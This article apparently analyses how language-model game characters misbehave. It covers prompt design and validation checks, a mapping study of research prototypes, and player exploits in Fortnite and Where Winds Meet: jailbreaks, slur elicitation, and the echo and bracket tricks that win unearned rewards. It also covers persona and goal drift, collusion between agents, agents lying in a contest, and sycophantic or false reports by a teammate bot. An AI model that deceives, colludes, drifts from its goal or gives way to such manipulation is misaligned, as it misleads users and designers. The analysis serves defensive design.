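# What games with language-model characters show about agent misbehavior

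## How language-model characters work and what counts as misbehavior

A non-player character, or NPC, is a game character that no human player controls, such as a shopkeeper, a guard or the villain's henchman. For decades writers scripted what NPCs say and programmers wrote the rules for what they do. In the past few years developers and researchers have also built characters whose lines come from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which produces text in response to text. A player can say anything to such a character and get an answer that nobody wrote in advance. In some games and many research prototypes, the model also picks the character's actions, such as handing over an item or lowering a price. The term "language-model character" covers both characters that only talk this way and those whose actions the model also picks.

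Designers who use language-model characters give up some control over them. Players talk characters into revealing the plot, and characters stop playing the part the designers wrote. People who deploy AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software with little supervision, worry about similar problems. An outsider may talk an AI office assistant into releasing a file, and an agent that runs for days may drift from its task. These similarities are the reason for the proposal to study agent misbehavior in games, where much of it may already be happening.

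The proposal treats games as natural laboratories, settings that nobody built as experiments but that researchers can study as if they were. Yang (2026), in *When AI Deceives*, used the role-playing game Baldur's Gate 3 this way, although its characters follow scripts. The developer, not the players, chose the dates of 54 updates, so Yang could compare 160,835 player reviews from the four weeks after each update and estimate how deception in the game affected ratings. Large updates added new content along with new deceptions, and the ratings reflect both, a common weakness in such work. Imperial College London's *When Games Become Laboratories* describes older cases, including a virtual epidemic and the economy of the space game EVE Online, and acknowledges that nobody had collected the epidemic data for research. Games with language-model characters have further advantages. Many unpaid players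 test the limits of the same character, and the game's software records exactly who owns what, so a researcher can check a character's words against the facts. A failure usually does little harm beyond making someone lose a quest. It is harder to establish whether behavior in a game carries over to other settings.

### One turn with an innkeeper

Marta, a character invented for this example, keeps an inn in a fantasy game. Her brother robbed a toll house and is hiding in her attic, and the designers want players to work this out from clues. A room costs 20 silver, and Marta may take up to a quarter off for a player who has cleared the rats from her cellar. A player who has done so types that the rats are dead, asks for the room at half price, and asks who is walking around upstairs.

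The model can't observe the game directly, so the game's software assembles a prompt, a single long text, and sends it to the model. The prompt opens with Marta's persona: she is fifty, curt, wary of townsfolk, ignorant of anything beyond her valley, and must never reveal who is in the attic. Working systems use similar information. In a 2025 competition that Sony hosted for in-game conversational characters, each conversation came with five blocks of background. *Model Fusion with Multi-LoRA Inference for Tool-Enhanced Game Dialogue Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists them as worldview, persona, role, knowledge and state. For the competition's weapon merchants, these included the world's currency, the merchant's age and looks, the job of selling weapons, descriptions of about twenty weapons in stock, and the place, hour and weather.

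The software then adds the recent conversation, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. For older events, the software stores notes about past encounters, searches them each turn, and adds any that look relevant, such as a note that this player insulted the beer four days ago. *Orchestrated Reality* (Huang, Li and Fang, 2026) describes memory in its game system as "injected, not recalled". Every turn, the model gets a fixed set of records about the player, the scene and the characters present, plus a few others that the software ranks by relevance. If the search misses the note about the beer, the model writes Marta's reply that turn without any record of the insult.

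The prompt then summarizes the game state, the facts held by the game's software: the cellar quest is complete, the player has 18 silver, and room two is free. It ends with the actions open to Marta and the format for the reply. *State-Inference-Based Prompting for Natural Language Trading with Game NPCs* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a merchant that haggles and must reply with a single structured record each turn. The record contains the spoken line, a label for the kind of conversation, and the items involved, so that the game can act on the reply without interpreting prose.

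Suppose the model returns a line in which Marta grumbles that half price is fair for a dead rat and that the noise is only the wind, along with a proposed action: a 50 percent discount on room two. So far this is only a proposal. Huang and colleagues let a change through when it passes three checks at once, which they write as

Valid(δ) = SchemaOK(δ) ∧ PermOK(δ, c) ∧ RuleOK(δ, R)

Here δ is one proposed change, c is the range of things the proposer may alter, R is the set of game rules, and ∧ means "and". SchemaOK checks whether the change has the right format. PermOK checks whether this character may alter this part of the world; Marta may price her own rooms but not the blacksmith's swords. RuleOK checks the change against the game rules, and Marta's discount fails here because it exceeds the 25 percent cap. The engine refuses it, and the room still costs 20 silver. If Marta had offered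 25 percent, the engine would have applied and logged the change, and the new price would have appeared in the prompt for her next turn.

The checks cover the proposed change but not Marta's spoken line, so she can promise half price while the till charges full price. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this gap. In one session of 24 turns, a character's missing finger kept switching between the left hand and the right because no field in the game state recorded which hand it was. Kim and colleagues closed part of the gap by having the model leave a blank for the price, which the software then fills in.

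### Talking and acting

In *Large Language Models and Games*, Gallotta, Todd and colleagues distinguish between a model controlling an NPC's dialogue and controlling its behavior. The difference determines how much harm a mistake can do. If Marta could only talk, she could still give her brother away, but the price of the room would come from a menu and the player couldn't charm her into changing it. The Sony competition had one task for conversation alone and another in which the merchant could also call functions in the game. Wang and colleagues describe functions that look up a fact, such as a price, and functions that take an action, such as "sell".

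Some designs also have characters act when nobody is speaking to them. *Pharos Night* (2026) describes a game design in which NPCs roam the map while the software calls the model every five seconds, and stop roaming when they detect a chest, a monster or another character. Microsoft's *project vega* explores characters that pursue goals and make decisions on their own, with only occasional guidance from the player. Google DeepMind (2026) presents SIMA 2, a companion that plays from the on-screen image using ordinary keyboard and mouse controls. Commercial games have broadly similar teammates too, such as PUBG Ally in the shooter PUBG. A character that acts all day has many more chances to go wrong than one that waits for a player to speak to it, and fewer people are watching when it does.

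### What researchers have built

The best count of such systems comes from *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games*, a mapping study accepted by *IEEE Transactions on Games*. Mian, Bradbury and colleagues (2026) screened 377 records from three academic databases, covering January 2022 to February 2026, and analyzed the 42 papers that met their criteria for relevance and quality. Fifteen of the 42 describe characters that only talk, fifteen describe characters that talk and act, and ten describe agents that act but don't have conversation as a main purpose. Some parts of Marta's turn appear much more often than others.

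| Component | Papers (of 42) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| World-state grounding (a summary of the game state in the prompt) | 29 | 69% |
| Rules or constraints on output | 29 | 69% |
| Short-term memory (recent conversation) | 25 | 60% |
| Long-term memory | 13 | 31% |
| Function calling | 7 | 17% |
| Safety filter or guardrail | 2 | 5% |

A guardrail is a filter, instruction or software check meant to stop unwanted output or actions. The last row counts only guardrails that run as a working part of the system. In 37 of the 42 papers, the remedy is a sentence or two in the prompt about who the character is and what it must not do. Only two papers address jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model disregards its restrictions. One of them studies the mystery game Vaudeville, whose players jailbroke the characters and shared the methods that worked. Mian and colleagues found no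 paper with a security defense beyond the prompt.

These figures describe academic prototypes. The search left out industry reports and unindexed preprints, and studios may well run filters they have never described publicly. Only 20 of the 42 papers concern characters that face players. The rest cover broader agents and simulations, including many research agents in Minecraft, where jailbreaking rarely comes up. Guardrails are scarce in both groups, but their absence is harder to excuse in characters that face players.

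### Four ways for a character to fail

Player exploitation happens when a player gets a character to say, reveal or grant something its designers meant to withhold. For example, a player tells Marta that he is her brother's oldest friend and has brought him food, and she sends him up to the attic. Shiomi, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Tricking LLM-Based NPCs into Spilling Secrets*, tested a simple version of this. Their prompt told a nobleman named John to hide his past in a secret society, and they asked him 30 questions, ranging from plain queries to reassurance to orders to ignore his instructions. They counted three leaks, but one may not be a leak, since John only expressed amazement that the other speaker had belonged to the society. The test used one small model and gave each attack a single message, whereas real players keep trying.

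*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines persona drift as a model's behavior gradually diverging from its assigned role. Marta starts out curt and ignorant of the wider world. Forty exchanges later she is cheerful, offers balanced advice in tidy paragraphs, and knows the capital's tax law, even though nobody tricked her. The paper cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. It also cites a suggested cause, which is that the original instructions carry less weight as the conversation adds other text to the prompt. If that is right, sending the persona again every turn, as Marta's game does, would not fully prevent drift, because the other text would keep growing.

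An agent can keep its character's voice and still drift from its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal its instructions gave it, and they separate drift through action from drift through inaction. For example, Marta, an innkeeper character, might be told to keep her inn solvent for a whole winter. If by midwinter she is giving free rooms to regulars who complain about money, she has drifted through action. If she deliberately cut her prices for a festival and never restored them, she has drifted through inaction, which is easier to miss because no single decision looks wrong.

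Collusion takes at least two agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes it in general as secretive cooperation between parties at the expense of others, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) ties it to the rules and objectives that a system's designer has set. Suppose the designers made Marta and the innkeeper across the square competitors so that travelers could shop around. If the two exchange notes and agree to charge 30 silver each, the collusion is explicit. It is tacit if they exchange nothing, but each watches the other's price board and stops undercutting. Tacit collusion leaves no messages in the logs, only prices that stay oddly high. Most research prototypes could show neither form, because according to Mian and colleagues, only two of the architectures they reviewed have NPCs that communicate with each other in a game or a game-like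 setting.

### Lies, blunders and inventions

When Marta blames the wind for the footsteps, she is telling a lie that her role requires. This is role-played wrongdoing, which means bad conduct that the character or the game calls for. Players often accept it as part of the game. In *Lies, Deceit, and Hallucinations*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 29 people play a game that mixed deliberate falsehoods by human writers with false statements that a language model had made up. Players tended to attribute lies that seemed intentional to the story. Falsehoods that seemed unintentional did not fit their idea of the game and were meaningless to them. But whether a falsehood seems intentional is a poor guide to where it came from.

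A better test is whether an action fits what the designers instructed the character to do and what they permitted. The lie about the wind fits both, while sending a stranger up to the attic fits neither. An action can also fit one but not the other. Suppose the prompt merely says to be generous to friends, and the cap on discounts exists only in a design document. A Marta who gives half price has then followed her instructions but broken the design, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the prompt.

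Misbehavior is harder to judge when the prompt neither permits nor forbids a lie. Marta's prompt has her lie about the attic but doesn't mention lying about the bill. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) ran a contest for resources among 20 agents that could announce whom they would attack next. The researchers counted an announcement as false when the agent's next move contradicted it. Agents made false announcements even when the prompt gave them no permission to lie, and did so more often when it expressly allowed lying, mainly by bluffing and diversion rather than outright backstabbing. An evaluator who ignores permission will therefore misread the results. But not every false announcement is misbehavior. Bluffing is ordinary in a war game, where a prompt that doesn't mention lying may implicitly allow it, and some of the agents may have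 changed their plans.

Incompetence and invented facts also break instructions, so the two questions alone cannot distinguish them from misbehavior, and it also helps to look at what caused the failure. When Kim and colleagues' merchant first quoted a price, the total was right 79.7 percent of the time, and 100 percent of the time once software filled in the number. A larger model got every total right without help. The simulated customers were there to shop and had no instruction to cheat, and the software fixed the errors, so the cause was bad arithmetic. About one in twenty of the merchant's trading replies also included goods it could not sell, most often an item it did not stock, listed with a price of zero or no price. This resembles Marta recommending a wine that is not in the game, an invented fact that researchers call a hallucination.

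A practical check is to make the same request to a fresh copy of the character, without coaxing or a long conversation beforehand. If Marta offers a polite stranger half price in her first reply, the cause is neither exploitation nor drift. The categories can still overlap, as when a player notices that Marta adds badly and exploits this by ordering in quantities she gets wrong.

All of this requires the prompt and the design rules, and outsiders rarely have either. Only 10 of the 42 papers in the mapping study include the full prompts. Someone who has only a recording of Marta saying that the attic is empty cannot tell whether a designer asked for that lie or the model made it up.

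## What players and journalists have reported from released games

The public learns about misbehaving characters in released games mostly from players' clips and screenshots and journalists' reports about them. Two games have had enough coverage to reconstruct what happened in some detail. In May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its online shooter Fortnite, and within hours he was saying things Epic had tried to prevent. In November 2025, the Chinese martial-arts game Where Winds Meet was released worldwide, and some players found that its characters would reward them for errands they hadn't done.

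### Darth Vader in Fortnite

Players who beat Vader in a duel could recruit him into their squad and talk to him over voice chat. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies and ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 turned them into speech. The voice imitated James Earl Jones, who voiced Vader in the films and died in 2024, and his family had approved. VideoGamer's *You can now talk to Darth Vader in Fortnite* lists the facts the game gave him to talk about, including the squad's names and weapons, nearby loot, and the distance to the storm that closes in on players. Vader also fought alongside the squad, but the news coverage was all about things he said.

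Epic took three precautions, according to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*. The first was Gemini's safety settings, which developers can adjust. Epic's team also wrote system instructions, the standing part of the prompt, and built filters against replies that would break Fortnite's community rules or could harm players. Some of the instructions soon became public after a Fortnite leaker known as Wenso dug through the code, Kotaku reported. According to VideoGamer's list, Vader must never use romantic language or "say or repeat any offensive word", and must avoid hate speech and attempts to extract his prompt.

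Epic released its AI-powered Darth Vader in Fortnite at 7 am Eastern time on May 16, 2025. By 8:30, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader and—surprise—players immediately tricked him* (2025), people were sharing a clip of the streamer Loserfruit, who had sworn at Vader while asking him about food. He repeated her swear words and told her that such vulgarity did not become her. The reply fit Vader's persona, since a haughty villain would scold a subordinate for swearing, and quoting the word is a natural way to do it. But it broke the rule against repeating offensive words, if that rule was in the prompt at the time. The published list is undated, and Epic may have added the rule later because of this clip.

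About 40 minutes later, another user posted a clip of Vader using an anti-gay slur. Fortnite's account on X replied that Vader had been answering the player's prompt "around 'carcinogens'". In the clip he mentions "the lexicon of carcinogens", and PC Gamer concluded that somebody had asked him for British slang for cigarettes. One such word is harmless in Britain but a slur in the United States. A filter that checks a conversation's topic would have classified this one as being about smoking, and the reply was correct. If Epic's explanation is right, the safeguards missed the word's second meaning, though Epic did not say which layer should have caught it.

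PC Gamer also saw signs that Vader fell for a prank caller's trick: giving a name that looks harmless in writing but sounds obscene aloud. Gemini writes Vader's lines and ElevenLabs' software speaks them, so a filter that reads only Gemini's text would miss the obscenity.

Aftermath's *Fortnite’s AI Darth Vader Has, Predictably, Been A Comedy Of Errors* quotes a statement in which Epic said it had pushed a hotfix, a small patch that needs no full update, "within 30 minutes of this happening in-game". Epic's public announcement came at 11:19 am, nearly three hours after Loserfruit's clip had begun to circulate. Both can be right, since Epic may have patched the game before posting about it. If Epic counted the 30 minutes from the swearing, the patch was in place by about nine and the slur clip appeared after it. That would fit Kotaku's report that players kept getting Vader to say slurs after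 Epic had patched the expletives.

Epic also penalized players who kept trying to make Vader violate his instructions. The company told Game File that he would eventually leave the squad and that the player could not recruit him again in that session. The software has to detect these attempts to apply the penalty, so Epic could in principle have counted them, but none of the coverage includes a count.

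### Characters that other people write

Epic controlled the prompt for Vader, a single character. On April 16, 2026, it gave a similar tool to people who build their own Fortnite maps, called islands. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) explains that a creator writes a prompt describing how a character thinks, what it knows and how it behaves, and then picks a voice. At that stage, creators could only test these characters. In July, Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) set July 30 as the date for opening them to players, and Epic Games' *41.30 Fortnite Ecosystem Updates and Release Notes* confirm that creators can now publish islands with them.

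The tool came with a new rule, 1.22, which Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules Change Log* (2026) dates to the same day in April. Creators may not make a persona that gives medical or mental health guidance, plays a romantic partner, or is designed to get around Epic's content restrictions. A creator who breaks the rules can lose the account. Epic had to worry about players with Vader, but with this tool the person writing the prompt may be the one trying to get past the filters, in which case a character that says something vile is following its instructions.

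Epic has kept tighter control of its own characters. In July it gave 36 Fortnite characters set voices and personas, some of which creators can't edit. In April the characters ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whereas Epic Games' current *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* describes models that Epic hosts itself. A character can therefore behave differently from the one people tested in the spring, even if its creator hasn't changed its persona.

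These characters can also trigger events in the game. Epic Games' *Designing a Conversation in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* shows creators how to add structured output, the kind of fixed record that Kim and colleagues' merchant returned for the game to act on. In Epic's example, a tournament is held behind a city gate. To get in, a player might have to reach a certain level and also convince a character that they are worthy, and the gate then opens automatically. The game stores the player's level as a number, but the model judges worthiness only from the conversation. If a creator drops the level requirement, a player can open the gate through persuasion alone, and players of Where Winds Meet had already found that persuading a character can take very little talking.

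### Unearned gifts in Where Winds Meet

Everstone Studio's *Where Winds Meet* is a free-to-play game set in tenth-century China. About 190,000 people were playing it at once on Steam, the PC games store, when PC Gamer published *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs*. Some characters have a chatbox that opens with a summary of the character's preferences and current mood, according to Sportskeeda's *Where Winds Meet Friendship system guide*. Players can click a suggested reply or type their own. A character might ask the player to hide some treasure, or to come back with more experience of the world. Characters the player has befriended occasionally send gifts.

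PCGamesN reported that a Reddit user called Hakkix found a way to skip the errands by repeating the end of whatever the character has just said as a question, as Solid Snake does in the Metal Gear games. If the character says to find the buried treasure chest, the player types "The buried treasure chest?" and continues this way until the character expresses gratitude and ends the conversation. Other players in the same Reddit thread had noticed that the characters put their own gestures in brackets, so they used brackets to claim they had fulfilled the character's wish when they had not. In GosuGamers' *Where Winds Meet players outsmart AI NPCs to easily get sidequest rewards*, one player hands over an imaginary cat and the character accepts it.

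Neither trick would work on a scripted quest. When a player picks up the chest in a scripted quest, the software records it in the player's inventory. When the player comes back to the quest-giver, the software looks up that record, and the condition for the reward is simply

chest ∈ inventory

where ∈ means "is in". The player can type or click whatever they like in the meantime, and the condition stays false until the chest is there.

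The chat characters seem to work on a different condition. All Things How, a site that publishes guides, describes a hidden check on whether the player met a "win condition" in the conversation, and ties the result to friendship ranks and weekly gifts. So the reward appears to depend on something like

Judge(conversation) = success

in which Judge is a model reading what the two sides have typed. This is a reconstruction from outside, and the coverage contains no explanation from Everstone. The bracket trick is hard to account for in any other way, though. If the software had looked in the inventory, it would have found no missing object there, however the player phrased the claim.

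Brackets probably work because the model receives the character's and player's lines as one text, in which brackets have so far marked things that really happen in the scene, such as the character bowing or sighing. A player's bracketed line has the same form. Unless the prompt specifies that only the game determines what the player has done, the most likely continuation is one in which the action has happened and the character reacts to it.

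The echo method is harder to explain. PCGamesN couldn't tell whether the characters gave up from confusion or exasperation, but neither word explains much about a model's behavior. One possibility is that each echoed question gets the character to elaborate, until the conversation contains so much about the chest that the judge treats the matter as settled. Another is that the character politely ends the conversation, as chatbots do when a conversation stops making progress, and the judge mistakes the friendly ending for a successful one. One test would be to send the same characters an equal number of empty or random replies. If those succeeded as often, persistence alone would be enough, without the echoing. No report describes anyone trying this.

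If a player typed in brackets that the last rat was dead, Marta the innkeeper might congratulate them, but her discount would still depend on the game's own record of the cellar quest. Console & PC Gaming suggests a similar remedy for Where Winds Meet, with inventory checks and explicit quest flags, which are stored yes-or-no values. These would work for the cases involving treasure chests and cats. They would help less with Zhao Dali, a despondent guard whom players can befriend by raising his self-esteem, because the game can only rely on the model's judgment of the conversation to decide whether he feels better. A designer can still limit the damage there by keeping the reward to something small, such as a weekly gift.

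The same distinction applies to AI agents that do real work. An agent that handles refunds can't check whether a customer is truly upset, but it can check whether a parcel came back. If it takes the customer's word for the return instead, it makes the same mistake as the characters in Where Winds Meet.

None of the articles about the tricks reports a reply or a fix from Everstone. They date from the first weeks after release, and the studio has changed the game considerably since. *Where Winds Meet New Update 1.008 Flies Out on December 2* (Co, 2025) describes a minor update meant mainly to fix console audio. Much bigger updates followed, and the game had reached version 2.0 by August 2026 (Everstone Studio, *Version 2.0 Patch Notes*, 2026). A studio can also rewrite a prompt or swap a model on its own servers without telling anyone. It is unclear whether the tricks, such as getting a gift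 for an imaginary cat, still work.

### Sorting the reported cases

Most reports from released games fall into four kinds, and an outsider needs a different piece of inside information to call each kind a failure.

| Kind | Reported example | What would confirm a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden speech | Vader says a slur | The rules on speech in force at that moment |
| False belief | Zhao Dali believes a player is carrying his child | The facts that his prompt contained |
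| Unearned reward | A character accepts a deed stated in brackets | The condition the designers set for the reward |
| Broken persona | A medieval character explains when tomatoes reached China | The persona, with the limits of its knowledge |

A character's false belief can make good fiction. PC Gamer describes a player who told the guard Zhao Dali that she was pregnant by him, demanded child support, and then told him that the child had died. GamingBolt's *What’s the Deal With Where Winds Meet’s NPC Chatbots?* (2025) says that the child had reached the age of 25 and that the guard fell to the ground weeping. A guard who cannot check a stranger's story may reasonably believe it, and a human writer could build a scene around that. His belief that 25 years had passed is harder to excuse, because he needed no outside facts to notice that they had not. But the reports mention no lasting consequence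 for the player or the guard. The bracket trick also produces a false belief, but it counts as player exploitation because the software then rewards the player for it.

In most of the persona breaks, a character knows something he shouldn't. Another player asked Zhao Dali what to cook with ketchup and potatoes. He suggested frying the potatoes, then conceded that ketchup "wasn't available during the Song dynasty" and that nobody in China knew tomatoes "back then". This is historically correct but breaks character, because he describes his own lifetime as a modern encyclopedia would. He didn't object to the potatoes, which also come from the Americas and reached China just as late. GamingBolt mentions characters who recommend ketchup without noting the anachronism. The persona writers may have told the model which century its character lives in, but the model still has knowledge of later centuries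 and can draw on it when a player asks about something like ketchup.

It is hard to tell whether erotic talk counts as misbehavior. Kotaku's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Finding Clever And Sexy Ways* (2025) includes part of a chat in which a character goes along with a sexual scene that a player steers through bracketed actions. The moderators of the game's Reddit forum removed the screenshot, so they clearly thought it unacceptable, but they didn't design the game. Everstone, the developer, may have forbidden such scenes in the prompt, or may never have thought about them. Explicit replies are clearly against the developer's intent in RyzaChat, a chat game built around the heroine of the Atelier Ryza series. SpiralAI and Koei Tecmo released it in Japan on August 25, 2026, according to Automaton's *Atelier Ryza AI chat RPG surprise-launches in Japan after delay*. Automaton's *Atelier Ryza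 AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players* reports that SpiralAI then warned players against exploiting loopholes to get such replies. SpiralAI called the method prompt injection, which means giving a model text that it will treat as an instruction.

Some of the lines that journalists collected are role-played wrongdoing, or not wrongdoing at all. Fu Lubao, a robber in Where Winds Meet, threatens violence unless the player hands over some treasure, and attacks a player who refuses and calls him a "little guy". This behavior fits his character. Vader is a harder case because he is a villain in a game for all ages. He told a player who claimed to have asked whether he spoke Spanish that it was a useful tongue for smugglers and spice traders. The contempt is in character, but Aftermath also lists mild racism among the things players tricked him into, so his persona and the community rules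 conflict here. Vader also commented on a Jeep that appeared in Fortnite under license. When a player agreed that the car was uninspiring, he said he saw little purpose in it. The line suits him and breaks none of the published rules, though the carmaker might have objected to it.

In some games, the player is supposed to fool the characters. In Suck Up!, a comedy, the player is a vampire who tries to talk the residents of a town into inviting the vampire indoors. The game depends on residents sometimes believing absurd stories, so counting every successful deception as a failure would make the game look much more dangerous than it is. Epic's city gate is a mixed case. Its designers want players to argue that they are worthy, and an exaggerated war record may be part of the fun, but a player who gets in by declaring in brackets that the gate has opened has skipped the game.

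### What clips and press reports leave out

One genuine clip proves that a failure can happen, though it helps if the company confirms it. GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025) could not determine how players had produced the slur clip or whether somebody had edited it. Epic's reply about carcinogens largely answered both questions. No company has confirmed the report of the bracketed cat, which rests on players' accounts and screenshots, but the trick is so easy to try that a false report would probably not have lasted long.

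These reports don't show how often characters misbehave. Where Winds Meet had 190,000 simultaneous players on Steam, and the articles about its characters draw on a handful of Reddit threads. Nobody outside the studio knows how many conversations took place over the same days, or how many players tried brackets without success. The failure rate could be one in ten attempts or one in ten thousand. Public games built for attacking a model record every attempt, but there is no such total to compare with a clip of Vader swearing. Epic's new statistics for island creators would supply part of that total, because they give the share of players who talk to a character and how often they do so, but they don't include how often the character said something it shouldn't have.

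Players also choose what to share, and they tend to pick what is funny. They are less likely to post a character repeatedly refusing to say a slur, or one making a mundane error such as forgetting the player's name or recommending a sword that isn't in the shop. Yet a studio might care more about those errors than about the ketchup. Clips therefore make spectacular failures look more common than they are and mundane ones look rarer. None of the reports from either game describes goal drift or collusion, but this is only weak evidence of their absence, because a short clip of one character could hardly show either.

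The number of articles is a poor guide to the number of cases. PCGamesN, Kotaku and GosuGamers all credit the echo method to Hakkix, and Kotaku and GosuGamers each acknowledge an earlier report. The claims also grew slightly as the story spread. PCGamesN reported that the character expressed gratitude and ended the conversation, and it described gifts as the reward for friendship. GosuGamers described characters "handing over treasure, gifts, and quest rewards". Confirming what reached the player's inventory would require a log from the game.

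It can also be unclear which version of a character a report describes. De Meo, in *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game's Best Feature*, recalls that in the version reviewers played before the worldwide release, the characters only repeated some set lines. Days or weeks later, the same characters were answering anything players typed. The press has not identified the model behind them. Players quoted by Kotaku thought it less sophisticated than ChatGPT. If they are right, that matters a great deal, because a trick that works on a small, cheap model may fail on a better one. Vader's case is better documented, with named models and part of the prompt, but it is still uncertain which instructions and filters were running when each clip was made.

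Some players also lost interest soon after the hotfix. Aftermath found players complaining that Vader had become boring, and one Reddit user wrote that he had been fun "for one night". The clips and articles come mostly from those first days, when the most people were trying to break him and Epic was still changing how he worked.

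## What studios have learned from their own live tests

Press coverage of Fortnite and Where Winds Meet leaves out the conversations in which nothing went wrong. Studios can record those too, and two companies have described tests with real players in some detail. Krafton, the Korean company behind the shooter PUBG, tested an AI teammate with more than a thousand people before opening it to the public in June 2026. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent analyzed logs from an AI coach for players of a commercial open-world game. An older dispute, over the text adventure AI Dungeon, began when monitoring found content in players' stories that required a response.

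### An AI teammate in PUBG

PUBG Ally, called Ella in the game, follows players' spoken orders and answers aloud. Two Krafton developers described the design in an interview with NVIDIA, whose models and software Ally uses. One model turns the player's speech into text, a language model decides what to say and do, and another model speaks the reply. The language model is small by current standards, with 2 billion parameters (numbers set during training). Everything runs on the player's graphics card because models in the cloud answered too slowly for a live match.

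Even a small model is too slow to aim a rifle, so Krafton left movement, aiming and immediate combat reactions to a behavior tree, a set of rules that programmers write and the game runs through many times a second. If a player tells Ella to cover a door, the model interprets the order, and the behavior tree controls how Ella moves and shoots.

Marta's game put a summary of the game state into her prompt every turn, whereas Ella has to look it up with tools. These report her own condition, her teammate's, the items nearby and the state of the fight in plain text. Her prompt defines these results as the only truth about the current match, and Krafton trained the model to check again instead of relying on results from a few turns ago. The developers say that her factual claims therefore trace back to values she has just fetched from the game, but this still depends on the model calling the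 tools.

All Things How's *PUBG Ally Duo* describes claims that are hard to reconcile with this. Ella marked an enemy more than 200 meters away, then insisted there were no enemies in sight when some were clearly visible. She said that a care package, a crate of supplies, was gone while it was still there. She also did not fire when an enemy shot from point-blank range. In the first two cases, she may have skipped the lookup or misreported its result, or the tool may cover less than the player can see. The behavior tree is the more likely cause of her failure to shoot. Unlike a video, a log of her tool calls could help identify the causes. These look like blunders, since nothing in the account suggests that anyone had tricked her or that she had drifted from her instructions.

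Krafton limited Ella to one map, one mode and a fixed list of items. She also refuses to discuss anything outside the match. All Things How found this flat, but it gives players fewer ways to make her misbehave than they had with Darth Vader. TechRadar's *Forget NPCs, now we have CPCs* (2026) called her "borderline sycophantic", based on the demonstration video rather than the game.

### Forty thousand matches

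Krafton's chief AI officer, Lee Kang-wook, described the testing of Ally in Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*. The company rented entire internet cafés and recruited over 1,000 PUBG players, who played about 40,000 matches, or up to 40 each on average. It kept replacing Ally with improved versions during the tests.

The 40,000 matches therefore tested several versions of the character. If errors fell over the course of the matches, the newer versions may have been better, or the players may have learned how to phrase an order. Krafton also ran surveys and A/B tests. An A/B test avoids this problem by giving different versions to comparable players over the same period. Ally's memory complicates even that comparison, because the same version can behave differently for a returning player than for a newcomer. After one tester asked Ally to watch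 for a Beryl, a type of rifle, it began finding the rifle unasked from the next match on.

Before any of this, Krafton had to decide what a good teammate was. It began with a weighted sum of measurements of Ally's speech and actions, which in its simplest form would be

score = w₁ × speech + w₂ × action

where the weights w₁ and w₂ say how much each part counts. Suppose version A gets 8 for speech and 4 for action, and version B gets 5 and 6. With equal weights of 0.5, A wins by 6 to 5.5. If action counts for 0.7 and speech for 0.3, B wins by 5.7 to 5.2. These numbers are invented, but something like this happened to Krafton: the testers ranked the versions quite differently from the company's metric. Krafton then released several versions with each update and adjusted the weights to fit what players valued.

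That is a sensible way to build a teammate people like, but a metric adjusted to fit one group of players will tend to agree with that group, so it should be tested on the rankings of other players. It also measures enjoyment, and a player may well enjoy a cheerful teammate who is wrong about the care package. Krafton's automated checks come closer to measuring misbehavior. They test whether Ally uses its tools properly and whether its actions match its words, which Marta's did not when she promised half price.

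The public beta ran from June 17 to July 1, 2026. Two weeks later, a Krafton research head told reporters that players dislike bots that play too well, and that the company wanted a humanlike partner rather than one that beats people (곽, 2026, *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"*). The AI and Games Conference's program entry for a November 10 Krafton talk, *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026), says the talk will cover lessons from testing and live deployment but gives no results. None of these accounts reports how often Ella made false statements in the cafés or the beta.

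### A coach that seemed to improve

Tencent's researchers did publish rates in *TactiNavi* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study of a language-model coach that tells players which characters to field and how to spend scarce resources. They sampled 1,122 of the coach's replies from three consecutive two-day periods, with a new version of the coach in each.

The paper's most prominent figures come from an offline experiment, not from measurements before and after an update. The researchers took 197 strategy questions from the logs and had the coach answer them again with different background material. It got 57.9 percent right when it had only separate facts about characters and skills, and 82.0 percent right with "strategy packages", which contain worked-out advice and the conditions under which it applies. The coach did just as well with a plain prose guide containing the same advice,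 at 82.5 percent.

The conditions made more difference when the researchers changed the player's situation. For example, if a lineup depended on a certain resource, they wrote versions of the question in which the player lacked it or the coach couldn't tell whether the player had it. The coach handled the condition wrongly in 18.1 percent of these cases with the prose guide and in 10.4 percent with the packages. The packages work better here because software checks each condition against the player's records and returns true, false or unknown. If the result is unknown, the coach looks further or asks the player. A character in Where Winds Meet with a similar check would have asked to see the imaginary cat. The comparison rests on only 36 original questions, though, and Liu and colleagues don't regard the difference as settled.

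The versions that players used hardly differed in correctness, although Tencent shipped 15 groups of changes between the first and the last, presumably believing that they helped. In the logs, correctness was 83.1 percent in the first period and 84.4 percent in each of the other two. When the researchers put the same 360 questions to the first and last versions, the last did 0.6 percentage points better, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.2 to 3.4, so the changes could have led to a modest improvement or a modest decline.

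### Why so many fixes look real

The likely explanation is that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. When Liu and colleagues reran the first version of the coach, unchanged, on questions it had got wrong, it got 38.4 percent of them right.

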